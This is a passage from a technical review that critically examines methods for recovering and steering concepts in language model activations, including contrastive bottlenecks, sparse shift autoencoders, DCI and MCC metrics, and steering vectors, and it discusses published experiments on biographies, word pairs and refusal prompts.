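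Unordered categories such as news, science and fantasy have no natural numerical values to correlate, so Mueller and colleagues turn each category into a separate yes-or-no variable. They average the correlations within each concept, then across concepts. For a concept with two categories, such as tense, the two variables are exact opposites, so one feature can match both. The usual one-to-one matching would require a second feature for the same information.

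Mueller and colleagues measure informativeness by a classifier's accuracy, and on categorical concepts even guessing scores well above zero. Guessing gives 0.5 for a concept with two equally common values and 0.33 for one with three, so an average of 0.42 over two such concepts would be no better than chance.

### The choice of probe

DCI scores depend on the representation, the probe and the measure of importance. At a rotation of 10°, disentanglement is 0.39 when importance is measured by absolute weight. It is 0.80 when importance is measured by the share of variance each dimension explains, which is proportional to the squared weight.

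A more flexible probe can lower the score of a perfect encoder. Suppose two factors are related by z₂ = z₁³. A nonlinear probe can predict either factor from either learned dimension, so it may divide the importance between the two dimensions. A linear probe without a penalty uses only the matching dimension and gives a disentanglement of 1.

Eastwood and colleagues compared scores obtained with neural networks and with random forests, which combine many decision trees, on photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors. A linear mixture of the factors, which should have an explicitness of 1, scored 1.0 with neural networks and 0.72 with random forests. The raw pixels had a disentanglement of 0.22 with neural networks but 0.84 with random forests, higher than either of the learned autoencoder representations they tested.

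## Results where the factors are known, and one case where they are not

### Two and three synthetic factors

Goyal and colleagues first tested their contrastive method on 20,000 synthetic examples. They built the behaviour classes so that each factor separates at least one pair, as their theory requires. They compared the method with two baselines that lack the contrastive loss. One trains the bottleneck only to reconstruct its input, and the other also trains it to predict the behaviour class. Each cell of the table gives the MCC, then the disentanglement score. The scores, like the proofs, come from the manuscript submitted for review.

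| Factors | Mixing function | Reconstruction | Reconstruction and prediction | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear | 0.76, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.21 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.81, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.00 | 0.91, 0.97 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, not sparse | 0.67, 0.00 | 0.76, 0.02 | 0.92, 0.90 |
| 3 | Linear | 0.77, 0.34 | 0.65, 0.23 | 0.94, 0.99 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.54 | 0.90, 0.92 |
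| 3 | Nonlinear, not sparse | 0.78, 0.51 | 0.86, 0.54 | 0.89, 0.89 |

Completeness is always within 0.09 of disentanglement. Informativeness is 1.0 in every case except the second baseline with three linearly mixed factors, where it is 0.87. So the baselines usually keep all the information about the factors but mix them, as expected when nothing in the objective fixes the axes.

In the last row, the second baseline has almost as high an MCC as the contrastive method, but much lower disentanglement. With two factors, a random rotation has an average MCC of about 0.90, so the contrastive method's scores of 0.91 and 0.92 on nonlinear mixtures are convincing only because its disentanglement is also high. The factors are mixed so little that a rotation could hardly lower the MCC. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 probably comes from distortion, where each learned number follows one factor,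 but not in a straight line. This is a good result, though weaker than the recovery up to permutation and scaling that Theorem 2 guarantees.

The second baseline is not quite the right comparison for measuring what the contrastive loss adds, because it includes a reconstruction loss and the contrastive method does not. A network trained on the prediction loss alone would have been a cleaner test.

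### Real biographies with rule-made behaviour

The next test uses 20,000 biographies from Bias in Bios, a data set that records each person's gender and occupation. Goyal and colleagues sorted the occupations into three levels by men's median salary in each occupation, then used a rule to assign the four behaviour classes from the salary example. They took activations from DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, and from the much larger Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

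| Model | Method | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Reconstruction | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| DistilBERT | Contrastive method | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-7B | Reconstruction | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-7B | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
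| Qwen-7B | Contrastive method | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reconstruction | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Contrastive method | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction alone does badly because a biography contains far more than gender and occupation, and two numbers can't encode it all. Training the network to predict the class makes it keep the information needed for that prediction, but doesn't determine how it arranges that information.

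The second baseline's informativeness scores, between 0.83 and 0.85, suggest that it learned little beyond the behaviour class, though Goyal and colleagues do not discuss this. From a code that recorded only the class, a classifier could identify everyone's occupation level but only medium earners' gender, and would have to guess the gender of everyone else. If the six combinations of gender and occupation level were equally common, it would be right about occupation every time and about gender two thirds of the time, an average of 0.83. The real biographies are not evenly divided, so the comparison is rough.

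The contrastive method scores 0.97 or more, so its codes must also contain the gender of high and low earners, which the class labels do not reveal. The theory allowed for worse results. With fixed labels, the network could have dropped gender for lawyers and painters, or recorded it in reverse. An encoder that reversed it would have an MCC of at most 0.67 if the six combinations were equally common, and all three models score well above that. The contrastive loss therefore seems to have provided the gender information missing from the labels in this experiment.

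The true factors take only two or three values, which lowers the MCC even of a well-separated code, so the scores of about 0.8 don't necessarily indicate mixing either.

The results are less certain than they look because Goyal and colleagues used each person's true gender and occupation to choose the network. From 16 combinations of depth and width, they picked the one with the best disentanglement score on validation data. They don't report how much the scores vary across the 16 networks, so we can't tell whether a network chosen without labels would have scored close to 0.86 on Llama or far lower. The synthetic results don't have this problem, since the network there had a fixed size and the researchers used the validation loss to decide when to stop training.

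The significance test is also limited. Goyal and colleagues divided the test data into five parts, scored each part and compared the methods with t-tests. This measures how much the scores depend on which examples are in the test set, but not how much they would change if the network were trained again from a different starting point. In the image experiments by Locatello's group, the random seed mattered more than the choice of method, so variation between training runs matters more here than variation between test examples.

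The data set may also be easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that Bias in Bios is too simple to validate SHIFT, a different method, which removes gender-related sparse autoencoder features from a classifier, because features for particular tokens are enough for SHIFT to work. An encoder can likewise find the gender of most people in these biographies from words such as "he" and "she". Recovering a concept without such markers would be a harder test.

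### The comparison with Llama Scope

Goyal and colleagues also scored sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the biographies. They used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and took one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000 from each of the model's 32 layers. The table shows the highest disentanglement score across layers for each of three ways of choosing features, with the same SAE's informativeness in brackets.

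| Features scored | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.68 (0.96) | 0.68 (0.97) |
| The two that best predict the behaviour class | 0.49 (0.56) | 0.66 (0.54) |
| The best one for each true factor | 0.76 (0.62) | 0.73 (0.59) |

The contrastive method scores 0.86 for disentanglement and 0.98 for informativeness on the same model, so it is ahead in every row. The middle row is the closest to the contrastive method's own task, because its two features are chosen by how well they predict behaviour. In that row, the narrower SAEs average only 0.08 across the layers. The wider SAEs do better at their best layer, but the paper's main results table includes only the narrower SAEs' score of 0.49.

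Two features may be too few for an SAE, so Goyal and colleagues also tested the narrower SAEs by adding features until informativeness reached at least 0.95. Disentanglement still averaged only 0.41, with a maximum of 0.46.

The contrastive network learns from the behaviour classes of thousands of biographies, while the SAEs learned to reconstruct activations before anyone defined those classes. These numbers therefore do not show that SAEs mix concepts more than the contrastive method does. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the difference in training and call their ways of selecting SAE features ad hoc.

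The definition of the occupation factor makes the comparison even less fair. Its three levels are thirds of a salary ranking, and we have no particular reason to expect a language model to represent them. An SAE with one perfect feature for lawyers, another for nurses and another for painters would do badly on this test, because no single feature would track the salary level. The contrastive network can learn the grouping from the class labels, and its many layers let it combine occupations that the model represents in different directions. The low informativeness in the bottom row fits this explanation, and Goyal's group also suspects that the SAE features are finer than the factors. A fairer comparison would train a small network on the SAE features with the same class labels, or use factors that we have some reason to expect SAEs to learn.

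### Sparse shift autoencoders on Gemma

In their main recovery test, Joshi and colleagues used the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and eight sets of text pairs, four of which they generated as word lists. The other four come from existing collections on truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal, and from the Bias in Bios biographies. They compared the SSAE with GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs trained on large general data sets, and with three other kinds of SAE that they trained from scratch. A linear probe with access to the concept labels serves as a supervised reference. The table gives the MCC of each method, with the standard deviation for the SSAE.

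| Data set | SSAE | GemmaScope | Best of the other SAEs | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, English to French | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Words, masculine to feminine | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Words, gender and language | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Words, French and German ("correlated") | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
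| Sycophancy | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 ± 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE scores highest of the unsupervised methods on every data set, and Joshi and colleagues report a similar pattern for the smaller model Pythia-70M. But several of its leads are small. On refusal it is ahead by about 0.01, a fraction of its standard deviation, and on the biographies its results vary so much between runs that the lead means little. The supervised probe beats the SSAE on all four existing collections, narrowly on TruthfulQA and by a wide margin on sycophancy and refusal, so it is the better choice when the concept is known and labels are available.

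The one large gain is on the correlated word list, 0.90 against 0.58. Joshi and colleagues take it as evidence that their guarantee holds up when concepts are correlated. Some pairs in the list change English to German, such as "Doctor" and "Arzt", and others change English to French, such as "Teacher" and "Enseignant". Only one of the two concepts changes in any pair. This is the easiest case for the sparsity argument, because the true axes need one change per pair and any mixture of them needs more. The list is presumably hard for other methods because the two directions overlap, since French and German words both differ from English ones.

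The overlap may also explain the size of the gap. Suppose half of the words are English, a quarter French and a quarter German. A feature that only distinguished English from everything else would then have a correlation of 0.58 with both the French label and the German label, which matches GemmaScope's score. The match could be a coincidence, but we'd expect it if the best SAE features responded to non-English words in general. The result supports the claim that SSAEs can separate overlapping directions. It doesn't test the harder problem of separating concepts that usually change together, which is what "correlated" more commonly means.

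TruthfulQA and the two single-concept word lists each have only one concept to find, so their scores can't show whether a method keeps concepts apart. The list that combines gender and language comes closer to testing this, because both concepts change in a third of its pairs. On that list the SSAE leads GemmaScope by 0.05, about the same as on the single-concept lists.

It is also unclear what some of the scores compare. Every pair in the English–French list changes language in the same direction, so a label for the change would be constant, and nothing can correlate with a constant. The labels presumably describe the individual words. But the theory's guarantee for the SSAE's encoder covers only differences between texts, so a high score on individual words would go beyond what Joshi and colleagues proved.

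The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. The generated lists have only 100 to 200 pairs each, which is very little data for training an SAE from scratch. A probe could also overfit on so few examples, which may be why it scores below the SSAE on the word lists despite having the labels. Joshi and colleagues tuned the SSAE's sparsity level and learning rate separately for each data set, but they describe a single fixed setting for each kind of SAE.

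However, their tuning did not use concept labels, which is a clear advantage over the experiments with biographies. They chose settings by how closely different runs agreed. The scores they plot, for two of the word lists, measure only this agreement, so they do not show whether the chosen settings also recover the true concepts best.

Joshi and colleagues say they do not claim SSAEs are better than SAEs in general. They describe the experiments as a check on the theory and leave large-scale evaluation to future work.

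### Sentences with controlled correlations

Mueller and colleagues tested SSAEs on a much larger scale. They trained on their 382,459 grammar-generated sentences, which vary in voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and tested on 1,007 more. They raised the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in steps from 0 to 1 in the training data, but left the concepts uncorrelated in the test data. They compared SSAEs with three other kinds of SAE, each trained with three random seeds, and with public SAEs trained on ordinary text. The comparison does not include the contrastive method, and it is not an independent test, because Joshi and Sridhar co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced SSAEs.

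Here the SSAE learned from randomly paired sentences, so this experiment tests uncurated pairs better than the word lists do. If all values are equally common, two random sentences differ in about 2.4 of the four concepts on average. Even so, the SSAE's MCC was the best or close to the best among the unsupervised methods. TopK SAEs also did well, though less so on positive sentiment. The SSAE beat the public SAEs on Pythia-70M but not on Gemma-2-2B.

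Supervised probes again did clearly better, at least until the correlation reached 0.9. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who knows the concepts in advance should use a supervised method. They also note that the SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well as those trained on the generated sentences, so specially prepared data may be unnecessary if a large general data set is available.

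Correlation hurt most methods only when it was strong. For the probes and SpADE, an SAE design that makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts, MCC stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. The SSAE's MCC stayed steady up to a correlation of 1, which Mueller and colleagues say its theory predicts.

The theory predicts that the SSAE cannot separate two concepts whose correlation is exactly 1. If a sentence is positive whenever it is about science and never otherwise, no pair changes one of these properties without the other, so the coverage condition fails. Mueller's group likewise says in a footnote that no method can be expected to separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

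A steady MCC does not contradict this, because the score could fall very little even if the SSAE merged the two correlated concepts completely. The MCC averages over 11 concept values, and these two contribute only about 15% of the total. A feature that added the two together would also still have a correlation of about 0.7 with each of them in the test data. The result therefore shows that strong correlation didn't damage the SSAE's score, but not that the SSAE separated two concepts that always occur together.

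Mueller and colleagues considered the MCC scores of all the SAEs far from ideal and used the DCI scores to find out why. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low because the SAEs split each concept among several features. To count these features, they trained probes that could use only a limited number of them. For most SAE types, accuracy levelled off at around ten features per concept, even for concepts as simple as past or present tense, but probes on ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50.

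The high disentanglement score should be discounted somewhat, because it tends to rise with the width of the code even when the features are no purer. The disentanglement also did not carry over to control. When the group steered with the best feature for a concept, other concepts often changed as well.

Some of the differences in score between types of SAE could also come from the layer, because the SSAEs used the last layer of each model and the others used a middle layer. Mueller and colleagues made this choice because the other types tended to do worse on the last layer in pilot experiments, so it probably gives each type close to its best score.

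### Refusals, where nobody knows the factors

In the last of their experiments, Goyal and colleagues applied the contrastive method to a behaviour that Llama-3.1-8B really shows, which is refusing requests. They collected 500 prompts of each of three kinds:

- harmful requests, from four collections used to test model safety
- harmless requests, from the instruction data set Alpaca
- pseudo-harmful requests, which sound dangerous but are not, from a benchmark of excessive refusals called OR-Bench

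A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example of the third kind. For each prompt, they used common refusal phrases such as "I cannot" to estimate the probability that the model would refuse. They then clustered these probabilities into high, medium and low, which became the three behaviour classes. The network had to predict a prompt's class from two learned concepts, without labels for which of the three kinds the prompt belonged to.

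Goyal and colleagues had no true factors to compare with, so they plotted the two learned numbers for each prompt and inspected the plots. With reconstruction alone, the three kinds of prompt overlapped. With prediction added, they formed separate clusters, but neighbouring clusters differed along both axes. With the contrastive method, harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts differed mainly along the first axis, and pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts differed mainly along the second. They named the first axis harmfulness and the second topic. The results for Qwen-7B were similar.

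The names are reasonable, because a pseudo-harmful prompt shares its topic with harmful prompts and its intent with harmless ones, so it should differ from each in one respect. If the axes match their names, the method has separated two concepts that a single refusal direction would combine. A developer could then use the difference to reduce needless refusals without making the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

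But the layout of the plot is weak evidence for the names. Any three clusters that do not lie on a line form a triangle, which some linear map will turn into a right-angled one with two sides along the axes. Such a map doesn't affect how well the network can predict the classes, and the contrastive loss rewards differences that lie along one axis. The method could therefore produce an L-shaped arrangement whatever the underlying concepts were. The clusters themselves are not very surprising either, because if the model usually refuses harmful prompts, sometimes refuses pseudo-harmful ones and rarely refuses harmless ones, a network that predicts the probability of refusal will separate the three kinds without any further information.

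The same results would fit other names for the axes. The three kinds of prompt come from different collections, which may differ in length, style and phrasing as well as in topic, and an axis that separates Alpaca prompts from the rest could reflect any of these differences. The researchers fixed the number of concepts at two and reused the network settings that had worked best on the biographies, where they had the true factors to guide them. Nobody knows whether those settings suit refusals, for which they had only about 1,050 training prompts.

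The study can show that the method runs on real model behaviour and yields axes that people can form a hypothesis about. One corner of the rectangle in the plot is empty, which suggests a way to test that hypothesis. That corner is for harmful requests about ordinary topics, such as a politely worded question about gardening chemicals from someone who plans to poison a neighbour. If the axes are harmfulness and topic, such prompts should land there, even though the network saw nothing like them in training.

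## Testing the directions by intervening on the model

If the two axes in the refusal study are harmfulness and topic, changing one of them inside Llama should change how often the model refuses. Goyal and colleagues did not try this, and they report no other intervention on a language model. Their scores show that someone can read a concept from the learned code, but not that the model's later computation depends on it.

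Joshi and colleagues state that their method cannot extract steering vectors. It has no decoder to turn a change in the learned concepts back into a change in the activation. An experimenter could search for an activation close to h whose code differs only on the first axis. But the encoder compresses thousands of coordinates into two, so many activations would fit, and training does not determine which of them a real text would produce. The published steering tests therefore use sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and supervised vectors.

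### What different interventions can establish

In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues sort claims about language models by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, using refusals as an example.

| Level | What the researcher finds | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
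| Intervention | Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

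The third level is easier to reach with a language model than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with a different activation. But to find out what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmless, the researcher must know which activation a harmless version would have produced. That requires already having the right concept direction.

A steering vector that reliably produces refusals is evidence at the second level. It shows that people can use the vector to control the behaviour. The group asks for more evidence to support the claim that the vector is also a variable the model itself uses. The vector should work on other kinds of text, have specific effects, and combine predictably with other interventions. Even then, another vector might have the same effects. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the group judged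 that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

### Steering with sparse shift autoencoders

In the SSAE paper, Joshi and colleagues first compared directions using held-out pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. They measured the cosine similarity between the decoder column for that concept and the difference between the two texts' activations. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The SSAE had higher similarities than the other methods, especially on the word lists that combine gender with language or French with German. Methods with a higher mean correlation coefficient (MCC) generally also had a higher similarity.

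Elsewhere the paper instead describes the measure as the similarity between the steered and target activations, which would be a much easier test to pass. If an activation has length 10 and changing the concept adds a perpendicular step of length 2, the original and target activations already have a similarity of 0.98 before any steering. Under either description, the test only compares vectors and doesn't involve running the model to see what it writes.

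The group next tested whether a vector works on new material. They learned an English-to-French vector from lists made up mostly of words for people and occupations, then applied it to words for household objects. The SSAE's vectors transferred well, while those from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. This supports the idea that the vector captures language rather than something specific to job titles. But the change of setting was modest, from one list of single words to another, and the group again measured success by cosine similarity.

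Only the third test measured the effect on generated text. Joshi and colleagues trained an SSAE on the Bias in Bios biographies and used the gender labels to pick the decoder column that correlated best with gender. They added this column to the last layer of Gemma-2-2B while the model continued sentences about people in male-dominated jobs, and counted the pronouns. Female pronouns outnumbered male ones at a strength of about 1, whereas the vector from GemmaScope, the public SAE collection, had to be added at a greater strength to get the same result.

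In the printed samples for a prompt in which a chief executive walks into a boardroom, all three unsteered continuations used mostly male pronouns. At steering strength 1, two of the three used mostly female pronouns, and at strength 2 all three did.

These samples don't show that the model came to represent the executive as a woman. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into a score for each possible next token, so adding a vector there is much like raising the scores of words such as "she" and "her". Once one of these words appears, the model tends to keep later pronouns consistent with it. In one sample at strength 1, the executive has "her knife" and then becomes "he" in the next sentence, which looks more like a change in word choice than in how the model represents the executive. Adding the vector at a middle layer would be a better test, because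 the remaining layers could then use the changed activation. The group also trained SSAEs on other layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found similarities around layers 13 to 15 almost as high as at the last layer, but this again compared directions rather than testing them by intervention.

Steering may also have had side effects in these samples. For the prompt "The CEO of the tech startup announced", the chief executive leaves the job in nine of the twelve steered continuations and none of the three unsteered ones. The vector might contain something besides gender, or the cause might simply be grammatical, since "announced her" and "announced his" both lead naturally to "resignation". Counting pronouns can't distinguish between these explanations, but forcing the unsteered model to continue with "his" would help.

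### A wider code lowers MCC and improves steering

Joshi and colleagues expect higher identifiability scores (MCC) to bring better steering. Their comparison of methods fits this, but their experiment on the width of the code does not. When they gave the code more coordinates than there were concepts, MCC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the four word lists, and from 0.93 to 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Yet the steering vectors became more similar to the true differences on every data set. They conclude that MCC alone is not enough to compare models, and that a higher MCC does not always bring better steering.

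This may be because the decoder's constant vector can account for most of the change when every pair changes language in the same direction. A single decoder column may then point in a different direction, although its activity could still track the labels. A wide code has many columns, and one of them, perhaps one representing a memorised word pair, may be close to the average difference.

Alternatively, steering may not require full separation. In the position paper, Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding the right subspace for a group of related concepts may be enough, and that only tasks such as editing individual pieces of knowledge need every concept separately. If so, MCC would penalise a split that doesn't harm steering.

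The agreement between MCC and steering across methods could also have a simpler cause. SSAEs learn from differences between paired texts, and the steering test is also based on such differences, which could help SSAEs score well whether or not they separate concepts. To test the claimed link, an experiment would need to hold the method, width and training data fixed, vary only how much the directions mix concepts, and measure what the model does.

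### Features with side effects

Mueller and colleagues tested specificity directly. For each value of their four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain), they set the most correlated feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They decoded the result and added back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder had not reconstructed, so that only the steering could change the model's behaviour. They then used a probe on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

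Let E_ij be the change in the log-odds of value j when they steer the feature for value i. They define two scores:

independence of i = |E_ii| / Σ_j |E_ji|

selectivity of i = |E_ii| / Σ_j |E_ij|

Both sums cover only the values of the other concepts, so steering towards "science" can lower "news" without penalty. Independence is low if other features also affect concept i, and selectivity is low if the feature for i also affects other concepts. Neither score has a maximum. A selectivity of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the side effects combined. A feature that affected everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the concept.

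The table gives the average scores. The second column is the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the autoencoders' training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
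| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering raised the intended concept but also had seven to nine side effects. With a selectivity of 0.3, the intended effect was only two to three times the size of the average side effect. Some individual features did far better. The best SSAE feature for Gemma had an independence of 1.67, and the best one for Pythia had a selectivity of 1.29. Mueller and colleagues had expected high selectivity because most features had seemed to respond to only one concept.

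This result is disappointing for SSAEs, because TopK SAEs were more selective in all four comparisons despite lacking the SSAEs' theoretical guarantee that each vector changes only one concept. Later layers can't explain this, because the group trained its SSAEs on the last layer and applied the probes there too. A decoder column that was a true concept direction would have no effect on an ideal probe for another concept. So either the columns mix concepts, the best-correlated column is the wrong one, or the probes are imperfect. Imperfect probes are hard to rule out, because a step of five times the highest activation goes far outside the probes' training data, and small errors in a probe grow with the size of the step.

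Mueller and colleagues then tested whether features interact. They steered two features separately, added the two effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. They repeated this at strengths from 0.1 to 5. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every type of autoencoder and both models.

Features can have additive effects even when every feature mixes concepts. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and of science by 1, while another raises them by 1 and 2. Steering with both raises the log-odds of each concept by 3, the sum of the separate effects, though neither feature is selective. We would expect this if the features recovered the concepts only up to an affine map.

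Because the effects add, doubling the first feature and subtracting the second raises past tense by 3 and leaves science unchanged. But to find this combination, a researcher has to measure the effects on both concepts, which again requires knowing what they are.

The result is informative for ReLU and TopK SAEs because the group used them to steer the model at a middle layer, so the effects had to pass through the rest of the network. It is nearly guaranteed for SSAEs, since a linear probe on the same layer adds up changes by construction.

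### Many vectors with the same effect

Suppose that a vector passes all these tests. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that its effect still can't show that it is the model's own direction for a concept. Let o(h) be the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens when the activation at some layer is h. For a small step along a vector v,

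o(h + λv) ≈ o(h) + λJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to h. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ will do as well, which gives infinitely many vectors that no test of the output can tell apart.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that such a v₀ exists. J has a row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a column for each of the few thousand coordinates of h. A matrix with more rows than columns may not send any direction to zero. J also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have an effect for another. The argument requires a v₀ that has no effect for any prompt.

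Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for ignored directions indirectly, by measuring how activations vary. Over 200 prompts, they found appreciable variation along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, and along 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048. But in any model, 200 activations can vary around their mean along at most 199 directions. Also, pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that J ignores the directions they found.

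Their main experiments compare vectors by their effect on the model's behaviour. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they averaged activation differences over 50 contrasting pairs of prompts to get a steering vector v. They then added a random vector perpendicular to v and used classifiers to score the generated texts for the trait. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 50 random vectors, the averages for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

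They also compared the tokens' scores directly, which tests the argument better, and found that perpendicular directions clearly affect the scores too. On Qwen, steering for formality moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them another 40.9. For truthfulness, the steering vector moved them 113 and the perpendicular vector another 118. On Llama, the perpendicular vector moved the scores 54% to 84% as far as the steering vector did.

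Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless see support in the finding that adding a perpendicular vector v₀ to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large on Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 times as large on Llama. But v + v₀ is a distance ‖v‖ from v, while the random vector is about √2‖v‖ away. If the model responded equally to every direction, these distances alone would give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, which matches the results for Qwen.

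The behavioural tests show only that many vectors can get similar scores when a test measures a single trait. A classifier reduces a text to one number, and a random vector in thousands of dimensions will usually have little effect on that number, even if it changes the text in other ways. Similar scores are therefore a good reason to measure side effects, as Mueller and colleagues do, but not evidence that the vectors are interchangeable inside the model.

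### Nearly opposite vectors, or weak ones?

In the paper, two vectors that pointed in very different directions had surprisingly similar effects. One was the average difference in activations, and the other was the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment on Llama, the vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, an angle of about 123°, but their effects differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. Across all ten combinations of trait and model, the cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the effects never differed by a Cohen's d of more than 0.26.

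Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as proof that very different directions can do the same thing. But two vectors that both do very little will also score alike, and the signs suggest that this happened here. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the calculation could just as well have returned the opposite vector, which for small steps would push the trait the other way. If both vectors had strong effects and nothing else fixed the signs, they would push in the same direction only about half the time, and the chance of agreement in all ten cases would be about one in a thousand. Two vectors with weak effects would score alike whichever sign the calculation returned.

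Comparing each vector with no steering would settle the question. The published effect sizes are based only on comparisons between steered texts. The plots of trait scores against steering strength start with no steering, but they do not include the principal components.

When the researchers tested their vectors on different kinds of prompts, adding a perpendicular vector had an effect of about 0.7 (Cohen's d) for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to extract the original vector. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but Cohen's d divides by the spread of the scores, so more noise should make it smaller.

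### Whether sparsity answers the argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath name sparsity as one of the constraints that might single out a direction, but they did not test it. An SSAE avoids part of the problem because it learns its directions from how the activations of real texts differ, not from the directions' effect on the output. If a_k is the direction for gender, then a_k + v₀ may steer just as well, but texts about men and women don't differ along a_k + v₀, so the training data rule it out if the assumptions of the SSAE theorem hold.

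This identifies where the model writes a concept, not how later layers read it. Part of a_k may have no effect on the output. In the extreme case Ja_k = 0, the SSAE would recover a real concept that the model does not use for its answer. Conversely, someone who only wants to control the model can use any of several equally effective vectors. The claim that a concept mediates a behaviour requires both a direction found from the activations and an intervention along it that changes the behaviour.

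### Inputs on which steering backfires

Average effects can also hide large differences between inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He made each vector from the average difference in activations over 250 pairs, then measured how far it shifted the model towards the answer that shows the behaviour on 500 test questions. The average shift was towards that answer, but on about a third of the questions the model shifted away from it. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 sets.

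Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. The first was how well the individual differences agreed with their average, measured by cosine similarity. The second was how well the activations for the two answers separated along the steering direction:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups along that direction, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Where the groups overlapped, steering worked less well and backfired more often.

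Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Low agreement may also occur because each pair changes several concepts at once, each with its own clean direction, in proportions that vary from pair to pair. This possibility matters more for sparse methods, because an SSAE could then separate the concepts and find a better vector, which it could not do if the behaviour had no linear representation at all.

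The thesis also contains evidence that close agreement accompanies good steering but doesn't cause it. Braun made vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. These additions made the individual differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. A researcher can use low agreement as a warning sign, but can't fix a vector just by writing prompts that raise agreement.

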